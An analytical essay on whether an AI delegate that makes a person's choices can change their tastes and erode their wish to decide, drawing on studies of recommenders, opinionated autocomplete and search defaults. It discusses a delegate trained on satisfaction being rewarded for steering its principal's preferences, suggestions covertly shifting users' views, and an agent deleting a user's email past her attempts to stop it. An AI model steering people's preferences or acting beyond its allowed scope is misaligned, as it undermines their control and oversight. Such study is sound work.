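# Whether an AI delegate that shapes its principal's preferences can remove the wish for control

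## The claim and the distinctions it depends on

An AI delegate makes decisions for a person, called the principal, and carries them out. For example, it might order groceries, book a flight or answer an invitation. Most questions about delegation concern whether the delegate does what the principal wants. Another question is whether delegating changes what the principal wants. Someone who lets a machine choose for long enough may come to like what it chooses, and may also lose interest in choosing. That person wouldn't complain about having lost control, because they would no longer want it.

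In an invented case, Ada gives an AI delegate the job of choosing her meals. It does this well, so after some months she lets it handle her purchases, and later her commitments, such as which invitations to accept, which evenings to keep free and whether to stay in the choir. Two years later, she likes its choices and, though she could take back any of these decisions, sees no reason to. These facts don't settle whether something has gone wrong, since Ada may simply have found a good assistant.

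*Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (Scott, 2012) tells an early version of the story as fiction. A magic earring whispers advice that is always better than what its wearer would have thought of alone. It advises first on major life decisions, then on breakfast, and finally on individual muscle movements. Of 274 recorded wearers, none regretted following it. The priests who prepared their bodies for burial found that the neocortex had wasted away. The story therefore combines two losses, the capacity to decide and any interest in deciding. One reader objected in the comments that the shrunken brains made the danger too easy to see, and proposed glasses instead, which would make salad taste amazing and a huckster look like a huckster. People wearing the glasses would have new tastes but would still make all their own choices.

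### Four steps

The claim about Ada has four steps, and each can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. The delegate's choices change her tastes.
2. The change reaches her wish to decide for herself.
3. For that reason, she stops asking for control.
4. Somebody (the delegate's maker, an observer, Ada herself) reads her contentment as consent.

In the glasses example, only the wearer's tastes change. Ada could likewise learn to love the delegate's lentil dishes while still wanting to plan Sunday lunch. Evidence that recommendations or habit change what people like to eat, hear or read is therefore weak evidence about whether they still want to choose, though it is much more plentiful than direct evidence about that wish. Ada could also stop asking for control because she has given up on getting it, while wanting it as much as ever. She would then behave as if she had lost the wish for control,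 but the claim would be false of her because she still had it.

There is some reason to distrust the inference from contentment to consent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for the potential to leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. They found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues allow that this may reflect a real desire to defer, and a thumbs-up on one conversation is very different from two years of contentment. Still, users' approval did not identify the conversations that left them in charge. Ruan (2026) makes a similar point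 about economics in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, arguing that a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to induce or narrow, and that people's choices are then no longer independent evidence of their welfare.

### Beliefs, tastes and the wish to decide

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. Suppose Ada used to choose steak over dal and now chooses dal. She may have learned from the delegate that the dal keeps for three days and that the steakhouse failed an inspection. This is a belief change, since she still values the same things as before. Or she may have learned nothing new about either dish and come to like dal more, which is a taste change. Her orders are the same in both cases. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that researchers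 often use the word "preference" for both, so work on manipulated preferences is frequently about manipulated beliefs.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, keep the two apart formally. At each time t they give the person a preference state θₜ and a belief state bₜ, alongside the state of the world xₜ, and write

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P( · | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here aₜ is what the system does, and mₜ is how designers have the interface present it. Together they help determine Ada's preferences, her beliefs and the state of her world at the next step. An observer can't see θ or b directly and has to infer both from what Ada does and says, but two years of dinner orders will fit more than one history of θ and b. Kanwal and Tran conclude that a standard based only on whether a system satisfies expressed preferences cannot distinguish respect for a person's agency from success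 at shaping what the person wants.

A delegate can also act against its principal's values without changing the principal's beliefs or tastes. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to back a project that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade this person that the forest is scrubland, which changes a belief. It might press the person into ranking economic needs above the forest, which changes a value judgment. Or the person, short of time, might ask it to draft a public comment, and the draft might misstate the person's view without changing it. Ada's delegate could misstate her views in the same way when it handles her invitations. Sharma and colleagues also describe actual harms, including cases where users adopted conspiracy theories and acted on them, or sent messages the AI had drafted and regretted it. But they mostly measured the potential for harm,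 because a conversation often does not show what the user values or does afterwards.

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how they may change. Ashton and Franklin give the example of a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. One of them also dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. The delegate's change to Ada's tastes was a favour by her own standards if she had long wished that she enjoyed vegetables, but it went against her wishes if she was attached to her family's cooking and wanted to keep her taste for it.

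The wish to decide is the preference for making a decision oneself, apart from any better result this brings. Ada has this wish if she would rather choose her dinner herself than have the delegate choose the identical dinner for her. Because the wish is a preference, it can presumably change as other preferences do. Whether it changes through the same processes as a taste for dal is an empirical question.

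### Why a decision stays with the delegate

Ada has taken nothing back in two years. Four things could explain that, and the claim is about only one of them.

Inertia means staying with an arrangement while preferring another, either through inattention or because changing it takes effort. Ada might like to plan her own evenings again and never get round to it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites the default on organ donor forms, which has a large effect on registrations because changing it takes effort. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a "zone of indifference", within which people accept a decision without further scrutiny. Authority can persist in much the same way. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 documented incidents by what broke down between people and AI systems. In 44 of them,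 authority granted for one purpose spread to others or outlasted its conditions. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, kept returning material from code repositories after their owners had made them private. The owners still wanted control and had tried to exercise it.

The difficulty of switching is a separate obstacle. Carroll and colleagues mention subscriptions that are far easier to start than to cancel. Wang and colleagues found that interfaces let people hand over authority but give them almost no way to limit it. In an extreme case, a director of AI alignment at Meta watched an agent delete her email, could not stop it from her phone, and had to get to her computer to end the process.

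Ada may also have lost the skill of planning a week's food. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, collect evidence of lost skill, including an observational study in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after months of working with AI. Their account of "preference inversion" is the closest recent statement of the claim about Ada. The term applies when a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. Without the loss of capacity and the failure to recognise it, they count the preference for help as rational delegation.

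That definition suits their purpose of explaining why people find it hard to resume control, but it is less useful for isolating a change in the wish to decide. It excludes both an Ada who can still cook well but has stopped caring to choose and an Ada who has lost the skill and misses it badly. They also predict preference inversion from their theory, whereas the evidence they collect is about skill. Losing the skill could still be one way the wish fades, since people on average prefer activities they find easier, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change*.

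The claim depends on the remaining case, in which Ada knows how to make the decisions and could take them back without difficulty or loss, but would rather not. An experimenter could try to isolate this case by eliminating the other explanations one at a time.

| What might keep the delegate in charge | What would then bring Ada back to deciding |
|---|---|
| Inertia | A direct question, with no answer filled in for her |
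| Cost of switching | A free, one-step return of the decision, with her records |
| Lost skill | Practice, or the right to choose while the delegate still does the work |
| No longer wanting to decide | None of these |

Asking whether Ada would take control back if it were free and easy addresses the top two rows, but not skill. She may also still want to decide but believe that the delegate decides so much better that the wish isn't worth indulging. To rule that out, the experimenter would have to keep the results the same whoever chooses and see whether she gives up anything, even a small sum, to make the choices herself.

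The experimenter would also need to know what Ada wanted two years ago, and what people like her want after two years without a delegate, because many people never cared to choose their dinner. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of each of nine everyday tasks they wanted AI to do. In 15% of ratings the respondent wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% none of it. People who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, by about 0.16 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4 after adjustment for other factors. This pattern is consistent with the claim, but it could also arise because people who never minded handing a task over were the first to try it, or because people tried it and learned that it worked.

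Wheeler and colleagues describe many respondents as wanting the AI to do the work while they keep the final say. One would let it find appointment times but wanted it to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". But only 8.8% of the usable written answers explicitly mentioned keeping review, approval or a veto. The question was about how the AI should do the task, so the other respondents may have taken their final say for granted or not cared about it.

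### Steering on purpose, by training or by accident

Suppose the delegate's score depends on Ada's satisfaction, and plain meals are easier to get right than the adventurous ones she used to request. It orders plain meals, and Ada comes to like them. Did the delegate aim to change her tastes?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for intention that doesn't depend on any view about machine minds. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if the money were coming anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would want the fire just as much if the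 car were going to be destroyed anyway.

Suppose Ada would come to like plain food even if the delegate kept ordering adventurous meals. If adventurous orders would then serve the delegate's objective equally well, the delegate ordered plain food to change her taste. If plain orders would still serve it better, say because they arrive hot and on time, changing her taste cannot have been the whole reason for them, and may not have been a reason at all. A refined version of the definition handles actions that have several reasons, each too weak on its own.

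A delegate whose training rewards steering its principal's preferences falls between one that steers on purpose and one that steers by accident. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the system's reward during training, whether or not the designer wants it. A delegate scored on satisfaction can gain by making Ada easier to satisfy, even if nobody at the company thought of it. The incentive doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a system may have too little data or capacity to find the strategy. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a recommender earns its reward when a user watches a video, and users watch anything that matches their tastes or is addictive. Matching tastes and serving addictive videos both earn the maximum reward, so the score may not show which the system is doing.

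A delegate may also shape Ada's tastes without any incentive to do so, as a workplace canteen shapes the tastes of the people who eat there. Her tastes might end up the same by any of these routes, but the remedies differ. A designer can try to remove a reward for steering her, but if the influence is purely a side effect, the designer would have to limit the influence itself.

### Change, permissible change and manipulation

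Almost anything that arranges a person's options will alter their preferences somewhat, so evidence of change alone does not show wrongdoing. Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and manipulation. In their framework, preferences respond to what people are able to do, the setting in which they choose, and what they actually do, because people come to like what they have been doing. On this account, Ada's delegate was bound to have some effect on her preferences.

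Whether a change is permissible depends partly on people's preferences about how their preferences form, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. They argue that people have good reason to accept influence that serves their own interests and helps with goals they already have, such as learning or deliberately cultivating a taste. Manipulation bypasses people's capacity for reflective choice, as subliminal techniques and induced addiction do, and leaves them unable to understand correctly why they have the preference. They call their framework preliminary, and it leaves many cases between acceptable influence and manipulation unsettled. Ada's is one of these, because she never asked for new tastes and nobody tricked her into them.

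Whether the delegate manipulates Ada then depends largely on whether manipulation has to be hidden. Carroll and colleagues think it probably does, because someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Ashton and Franklin side with philosophers who hold that people can be manipulated while fully aware of the manipulation and how it works. Ada knows that the delegate picks her food. On the first view, this largely clears the delegate of manipulation if she also assents to the effect on her tastes, which she may never have considered, while on the second view her knowledge does little to clear it.

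The law may draw the line in yet another place. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) criticises the Act, then still a draft, for prohibiting the distortion of behaviour but not of preferences. A system could change someone's preferences now, and the harmful behaviour might follow only much later, so no single week of Ada's orders would look distorted.

Sorting Ada's case under Franklin and colleagues' scheme requires knowing her meta-preferences, which may also have changed. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they warn that a recommender could change them first so that its later changes to ordinary preferences would pass the test. Philosophers have long worried about adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to the options they have. If Ada now says she is glad to have become someone who doesn't fuss over choices, the same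 two years may have produced that approval.

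## How recommendations and suggested text change beliefs, tastes and opinions

The first step of the claim about Ada is that her delegate's choices change her tastes. Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, the programs that select which films, songs, products or posts a person sees first. A recommender has less power than Ada's delegate because the person still makes the final choice, but it is much easier to study because researchers can randomise what it shows.

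Suppose that at first the delegate only offered Ada a menu, and one week it moved dal to the top and she ordered it. She might not have thought of dal until she saw it there, or she might have taken its position as a sign that she would like it. Or her tastes might have changed after weeks of such menus.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, use a model of choice that helps to separate these cases. Slightly simplified, a person chooses

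c = argmax E[u(y)], for y in Γ

which means the option y with the highest expected value among those in Γ, the set of options the person is considering. The function u gives how much the person values an option, and E averages over their uncertainty about what the option is like. A recommendation can add dal to Γ, change the beliefs behind E, or change u. Aridor and colleagues study the first two effects, which they call exposure and information. They hold tastes fixed: each person has a settled liking for each film and discovers it by watching.

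An experimenter who wants to isolate one of these effects has to hold the others constant. To separate information from exposure, the experimenter must show people two equally promising films equally often and recommend only one. Separating taste from information is harder, because the experimenter has to measure what people believe about the options, or make sure that everyone knows the same things, and then check whether their rankings still differ. Everyone must also choose from the same menu at that point, or their choices may differ only because the system now offers them different things.

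### The MovieLens experiment

MovieLens is a free, noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't host them. Users rate films they have seen, and the site predicts how they would rate others. Aridor and colleagues ran an experiment there over six months in 2021, and their main analysis covers 1,006 users. For each user, they took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into a control set, an exposure set and a recommendation set of 250 each. They went down the list three films at a time, randomly assigning one to each set. The three sets therefore had about the same predicted ratings, and the experiment could compare them for the same user.

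When users visited the site, a survey showed them the titles and posters of ten films from the exposure and recommendation sets. For each film they hadn't seen, users predicted how they would rate it and said how sure they were. The survey didn't include the site's predicted ratings or links to further details. The home page then showed users a row of eight "top picks", all from the recommendation set, with their predicted ratings. Films in the control set appeared in neither place, though users could still come across them elsewhere.

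The table gives the chance that a user watched a film, in percentage points. The bottom two rows cover only trios in which the user actually saw at least one film through the survey or the top picks.

| Films compared and how viewing was counted | Control set | Added by exposure | Added on top by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All films, any new rating | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All films, stricter count | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
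| Trios with a film shown, any new rating | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Trios with a film shown, stricter count | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Recommendation increased viewing on every measure, but the effect of exposure depended heavily on the measure. The looser measure counts a film as watched if the user rated it during the experiment. A survey that mentions a film could easily prompt someone to rate it even if they saw it years ago, which would inflate the effect of exposure. The stricter measure requires that the user had earlier marked the film as unseen or gave a viewing date within the experiment. On that measure, exposure had very little effect, while recommendation more than doubled the chance of viewing. Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommenders influence people largely by informing them.

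However, some of the 1.8-point gap between the exposure and recommendation sets may come from users seeing the recommended films again, rather than from information about them. These films appeared in the survey like the others and then again on the home page, where users could click through to a synopsis and trailer.

Users' reported beliefs give a more direct test. Users were about one percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star they expected to give it. They were about three points less likely to watch the films they felt most unsure about than the films they felt least unsure about. On average, though, a recommendation did not measurably change either their expected rating or their uncertainty. It had an effect only where users had been very unsure, when it reduced their uncertainty and brought their expected rating closer to the site's prediction.

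Even there, the estimated changes are small. For a user who began at maximum uncertainty, uncertainty changed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expected rating by about a twentieth of a star. Given how strongly beliefs predicted viewing, changes of this size would explain roughly a tenth of a percentage point of the effect on viewing. But the researchers could ask again only about films that users still hadn't watched. If a recommendation persuaded someone to watch a film, that film left the sample. Recommendations changed viewing for about two films in a hundred, so large changes of belief about those two would hardly show in the answers about the other ninety-eight.

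Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, whereas exposure alone had no effect. Users who opened the page became more certain, and their expectations moved about a fifth of a star closer to the site's prediction. The researchers did not randomise who opened the page, so this last result is a correlation. Still, it is consistent with people treating a recommendation as a reason to find out more.

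The experiment did not measure taste change, so none of this shows that recommendations do not change tastes. Films may also be a poor place to look for such change, because people mostly watch a film once, while Ada eats dal every week.

Learning can also look like a change in taste. Aridor and colleagues found that users were less uncertain about films similar to ones they had already watched, and that lower uncertainty was associated with more viewing. So someone who watches a film noir on the site's recommendation may go on to watch several more because they now know what to expect, even though their tastes haven't changed. Ada's run of lentil dinners could have the same explanation.

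A record of beliefs would help show where such a change came from. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) describe a second round of data collection on MovieLens, from March 2023 to May 2024, in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset*. They point out that people may not watch a kind of film because they are unsure about it or because they know they dislike it, and that stated beliefs, unlike viewing records, can distinguish between these reasons. If Ada's delegate had asked what she expected of each dish before she first ate it, she could now check how much of the change came from learning that her expectations were wrong.

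### Ratings and repetition

An older experiment on the same site came closer to measuring liking itself. In 2003, Cosley, Konstan and colleagues at the University of Minnesota had users re-rate films while looking at supposed predictions, some of which the researchers had skewed away from the user's earlier rating. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad*, users were generally consistent but tended to move towards the skewed prediction, and some switched between negative and positive ratings. First-time ratings also shifted towards the prediction, whether or not it was skewed.

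The false numbers may have changed these users' ratings without changing how much they liked the films. The users had already seen the films, so they weren't relying on the prediction to learn what watching would be like. But someone who half remembers a film may use the number as a clue to what they thought at the time, or to decide whether "quite good" means three stars or four. Checking whether they then choose to watch the film again, or others like it, would be a better test of taste.

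Users also expressed dissatisfaction with the inaccurate predictions, and Konstan concluded that a system that lies gains some influence in the short term but loses trust in the long term. The risk of losing trust offers Ada little protection, because a delegate can steer her towards lentils without telling her anything false.

Repetition is a more plausible way to change someone's tastes. In what psychologists call the mere-exposure effect, people come to like a thing more through repeated contact, without learning anything that would justify liking it. In the MovieLens experiment, "exposure" instead means getting someone to consider a film at all, and seeing a poster once or twice would be a weak test of the psychological effect. Ada's dinners would be a stronger test. An experimenter could randomise how often people ate dal, give everyone the same information about it, and months later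 offer them all the same choice of dishes.

### When the feed changes instead of the person

In the spring of 2022, a large Chinese short-video platform tried to persuade its users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of users, the platform gave these clips a higher ranking score between 1 and 5 a.m., until one appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. About 18% of the first group received a clip during the campaign, compared with 2% of the second. That week, the first group used the app 14.75% more than the second in the small hours, and 2.18% more overall.

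The campaign lasted about a week, but eight weeks later night-time use was still 3.6% higher in the treated group. From the users' behaviour alone, one might infer that the clips had given them a lasting taste for staying up on their phones.

Luo and colleagues argue instead that the users' tastes stayed the same and the recommender became better at detecting them. In their view, the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence of its mistake. The campaign's clips provided that evidence, and the recommender adjusted. After the campaign, the treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games and anime, which tended to go with an interest in celebrities, and a smaller share of books and cars.

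Several results support this account. Across 38 categories of video, recommendations rose most for those that had appeared most often alongside celebrity content before the campaign. Viewing of live broadcasts, which lay outside the short-video ranking system, did not increase. But users also watched a larger share of the videos the platform recommended in almost every category. Luo and colleagues think this is because the recommender had also become better at choosing videos within each category, though they accept that they cannot fully rule out that users had become more attached to the platform. Celebrity recommendations rose most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of such content, as their account predicts, but the differences between these groups of users are not statistically significant.

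A deeper difficulty is that the recommender learns from what people watch. If the clips had changed some users' tastes, those users would have watched different things and the recommender would have adjusted their feeds to match, so the feed data might look much the same whether or not tastes had changed. To separate changed tastes from the recommender's learning, the platform could have kept the campaign's data out of the recommender's training, or given both groups an identical feed afterwards and recorded what they watched. Luo and colleagues report neither test. Their experiment therefore shows that a brief change in the feed can have lasting effects on behaviour, and provides good but incomplete evidence that the recommender's learning was the main cause.

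The same ambiguity applies to Ada. If the delegate's choices please her more than they did two years ago, it may have learned her tastes, or she may have come to like what it chooses. A simple way to check whether her tastes have changed would be to show her some of the menus it proposed in its first month and see whether she likes them more than she did then.

Experiments on social media feeds also suggest that behaviour can change without opinions changing. Luo and colleagues cite Guess and colleagues (2023) for evidence that people use a platform less when a chronological feed replaces the algorithmic one. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) notes that Guess and colleagues found no short-term filter-bubble effect on political attitudes. But it also cites work by Levy (2021) indicating that algorithmic exposure to news can amplify polarisation, and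 a null result over a short period is only weak evidence about effects over years.

### Simulating the longer run

Because platforms rarely let outsiders run long experiments, researchers often simulate how people and recommenders interact. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), simulated shoppers based on real Amazon customers either pick an item from a recommended list or choose for themselves. The recommender periodically retrains on their purchases. In the simulation, individual shoppers' purchases became more varied, mainly among medium and heavy buyers, while total demand became concentrated on a few popular products.

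In a 2026 paper, the team added listening records from the music service Last.fm and ran eight recommenders for two simulated years. By the end, individuals who relied more on recommendations generally had more varied consumption, especially in music. But at any fixed level of reliance, individual consumption became less varied over time. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the apparent gains in individual diversity illusory.

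The simulated people's tastes narrowed at every tested level of reliance on recommendations, including zero. At least part of the cause must therefore lie in how the model represents people's own choices, so the result does not by itself show that recommenders gradually narrow people's tastes.

When simulated users choose for themselves, they draw on a pool in which 40% of items are generally popular, 40% are ones they have often chosen before, and 20% are new to them. They then favour items with a high value of

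V = c + G · log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + ξ

Here s is the item's popularity, G measures how unevenly the user has spread past choices across items, λ sets a bonus for rare items, and ξ is random noise. The term c reflects how active the user is and is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect which one they pick. Only ξ is specific to a given user and item, and the simulation redraws it at every step, so the formula doesn't represent any lasting preference, such as for jazz over metal.

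A user's past still matters, because previous choices fill much of the pool. The researchers update the pool and the popularity figures every simulated month, and choices drift towards what people have already chosen. This drift follows from an assumption about people, so the simulation isn't evidence that real tastes drift this way, though it may be a reasonable description of habit. The simulation is more informative about the recommenders, because it shows how differently they behave when people respond to them in the same way. On the Amazon data, for instance, some recommenders more than doubled the overlap between different people's purchases as reliance went from none to complete, while others had much weaker effects.

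### Opinions and suggested text

Researchers can measure any effect of writing assistants on opinions more cleanly, because they can ask people for their views afterwards, away from the assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used an AI assistant set to argue for one side. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Their answers in a later attitude survey also moved towards the assistant's side.

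Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues have since published two further experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words from the language model GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could insert them by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Everyone then answered a survey in which the researchers had hidden the question about testing among unrelated ones.

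On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant held attitudes nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote unaided. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Scientific American reports the same pattern across the study's topics. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the live suggestions.

The researchers included the list to test whether the arguments alone could explain the shift. Its weaker effect suggests that writing with the assistant has some influence beyond the arguments it supplies. But the difference might still be partly due to information, since people may pay more attention to an argument that appears while they are looking for their next sentence than to one they read earlier in a list.

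The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured how each person's opinions changed. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, then assigned them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned conservative or liberal depending on the topic. The opinions of participants who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not.

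Warning participants about the bias, either before they began to write or immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift in their opinions. Most people who saw biased suggestions considered the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The advance warnings also matter for the dispute over whether manipulation has to be hidden, because people who received them had been told about the bias and were still influenced.

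How long the shift lasts is unknown. In the second experiment, the gap of several weeks came before the writing task, and the researchers measured only short-term effects afterwards. They also didn't test whether repeated use would increase the shift or whether people would get used to the suggestions and ignore them. These are the most important missing results for Ada, who has had her delegate for two years.

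The experiments also did not identify why attitudes shifted. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible explanations: people may adjust their stated attitude to match what they wrote, they may infer their attitude from what they wrote, or the assistant's arguments may come to mind more easily. The shift might fade within days if the arguments are only easier to recall. It could last longer if people inferred their attitude from their writing, because they may go on to act on that inference.

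It's also unclear whether the participants' beliefs or their values changed. Someone who becomes more supportive of standardised testing may now think that tests predict success at university, or may care more about treating every applicant alike. A single question about support for testing can't distinguish between these changes. The experiments are good evidence that suggested text changes opinions in the short term, but weaker evidence that it changes what people value.

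An assistant can also change what people say without changing their minds. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions. An AI model then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, bullet points or own paragraph, and the researchers asked people to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly making minor changes. Some who left a paragraph unedited presumably found it accurate, while others may have accepted a poor one to save effort.

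None of these experiments measured whether people still wanted to form their own opinions. The closest evidence is about whether people felt they were forming their own. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant still felt in control when they accepted its suggestions. One participant disagreed with the assistant's stance but accepted a few suggestions anyway, while thinking about how to delete them. Several acknowledged that suggestions could take their text in directions they hadn't intended, and good experiences made people trust and rely on the assistant more. Someone who believes they already have control might never ask for it back, even if they want it as much as ever.

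## How people come to prefer what was chosen for them

A recommender leaves the final choice to the person, but Ada's delegate orders the dal for her, and she eats it. If she is still eating it months later, her orders will look the same whether she has come to like it or has never got round to asking for anything else.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment that can distinguish these explanations, though it studied search engines rather than dinners. In the spring of 2024, 2,354 US computer users installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96% of them did most of their searching on Google.

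### Paying Google users to try Bing

The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments. In the Active Choice treatment, people had to choose a default search engine and then saw instructions for setting it. This removed inertia, because everyone had to consider the choice and switching took almost no effort.

People in the Switch Bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by making Bing their default for two weeks. Afterwards they answered the same question as the Active Choice group, with the same help and no money at stake. People in the Default Change group could earn $10 by using Bing for two days, and then received no further instructions.

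| Group | Time on Bing | When the survey asked which engine they wanted | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Choice | None | At the start | 1.2% switched to Bing |
| Switch Bonus ($10) | Two weeks | After the two weeks | 58% switched for the money, and 33% of those then chose to keep Bing |
| Default Change | Two days, then as long as they liked | Never | 81% accepted, and 46% of those still used Bing after two months |

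Hardly anyone in the Active Choice group wanted Bing, so inertia was not keeping most of these people on Google. Yet more than half of the Google users had given their browser's default as a reason for using it. The default may have introduced them to Google, but by the time of the experiment they preferred it, or thought they did.

After two weeks of using Bing, a third of those who switched for $10 no longer preferred Google. Even if people who took the money cared less about Google to begin with, that can't explain the result, because the experiment randomly assigned who got the offer to try Bing first. In the last week, Bing had 22% of searches across the whole Switch Bonus group, including people who had refused the offer, compared with 2.5% in the Active Choice group. Both groups had been asked directly and could switch easily.

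People in the Default Change group could again stay with a search engine out of inertia. Among those who had accepted the offer, Bing's share of searches fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of those who had stayed with Bing why, 38% said they preferred it. Another 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, so their continued use was not a sign of approval.

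Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of demand to these results and estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, and that the effort of switching is worth less than a cent per fortnight. Inertia in this setting therefore comes almost entirely from users not thinking about the choice. It could be stronger for Ada, because changing a search engine takes a minute, whereas she would have to plan her meals every week if she took them back.

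Like the participants, Ada agreed to the arrangement. But the people most attached to Google mostly refused to switch (even with an offer of $25, about a quarter of searches stayed on Google), so the experiment doesn't show how regularly using Bing would have affected them. It also measured only which search engine people wanted, not whether they cared about choosing one for themselves.

### A small change that tipped many choices

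According to the model, the median user of the Chrome browser would at first have wanted $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks. After using it for two weeks, that user would have wanted $2.99 to continue for another two. A change of 21 cents could make a third of people switch because many users had been almost indifferent. A payment of $1 was enough to raise Bing's share of searches to 31%.

The 21 cents comes from a model in which experience raises everyone's valuation of Bing by the same amount, and it is the amount that best fits the choices. The researchers didn't measure each person's change, so some people might have become keen on Bing while others didn't change at all. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 58 cents.

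Still, the result gives us reason not to judge how much someone has changed by how many of their choices have changed. If Ada never much minded whether she had dal or pasta, two weeks of dal could reverse her ranking without changing her tastes in any way she would notice. Leaving the choir would be a bigger change if she used to love it. A delegate that handles hundreds of small decisions could lead its principal to reverse many choices that together matter very little, and one that matters a great deal.

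### "Better than expected" and "got accustomed"

The researchers also asked people in the Switch Bonus group why they had kept Bing, and let them give several reasons. Of these people, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. Only 5% said they had wanted to use it all along.

Someone who finds Bing better than expected has corrected a belief and now knows which search engine suits them, though their tastes may not have changed. A person who has got used to Bing may have learned nothing about its quality, but they know where things are on the page, and Google would now feel slightly strange. If they had spent the two weeks on another search engine, they might have become attached to that one instead.

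Allcott and colleagues recognise this difference, but their main model treats both as a rise in the perceived quality of Bing. In an appendix, they reinterpret the whole effect as habit, in two versions. In one, people who get used to Bing stay used to Google as well. In the other, a habit for one engine replaces the habit for the other, so people who go back have to readjust. The predicted market shares hardly change under either version, and the estimated benefits to users change only modestly. A competition regulator therefore doesn't need to settle whether the effect is habit, but it matters for Ada, because if habit explains her contentment, that contentment is weak evidence that the delegate found something better for her.

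Other results from the experiment offer limited and mixed evidence. For some people who accepted $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, moving the most relevant links to the bottom. These users noticed the lower quality, and on a five-point scale comparing the two engines, they raised Bing's overall rating by only about 0.16 points after two weeks, compared with about 0.54 for people with ordinary Bing. Yet the reversal reduced later use of Bing by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If people had kept Bing mainly because its results were better than they had feared, worse results should have driven more of them away. The estimate is too imprecise to settle this, since it is compatible with a drop of up to 9 points.

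People's ratings of Bing's privacy also rose, by about as much as their ratings of its overall quality. People are unlikely to learn much about how a company handles data from two weeks of searching. Perhaps using Bing made them like it more in general, which raised their ratings.

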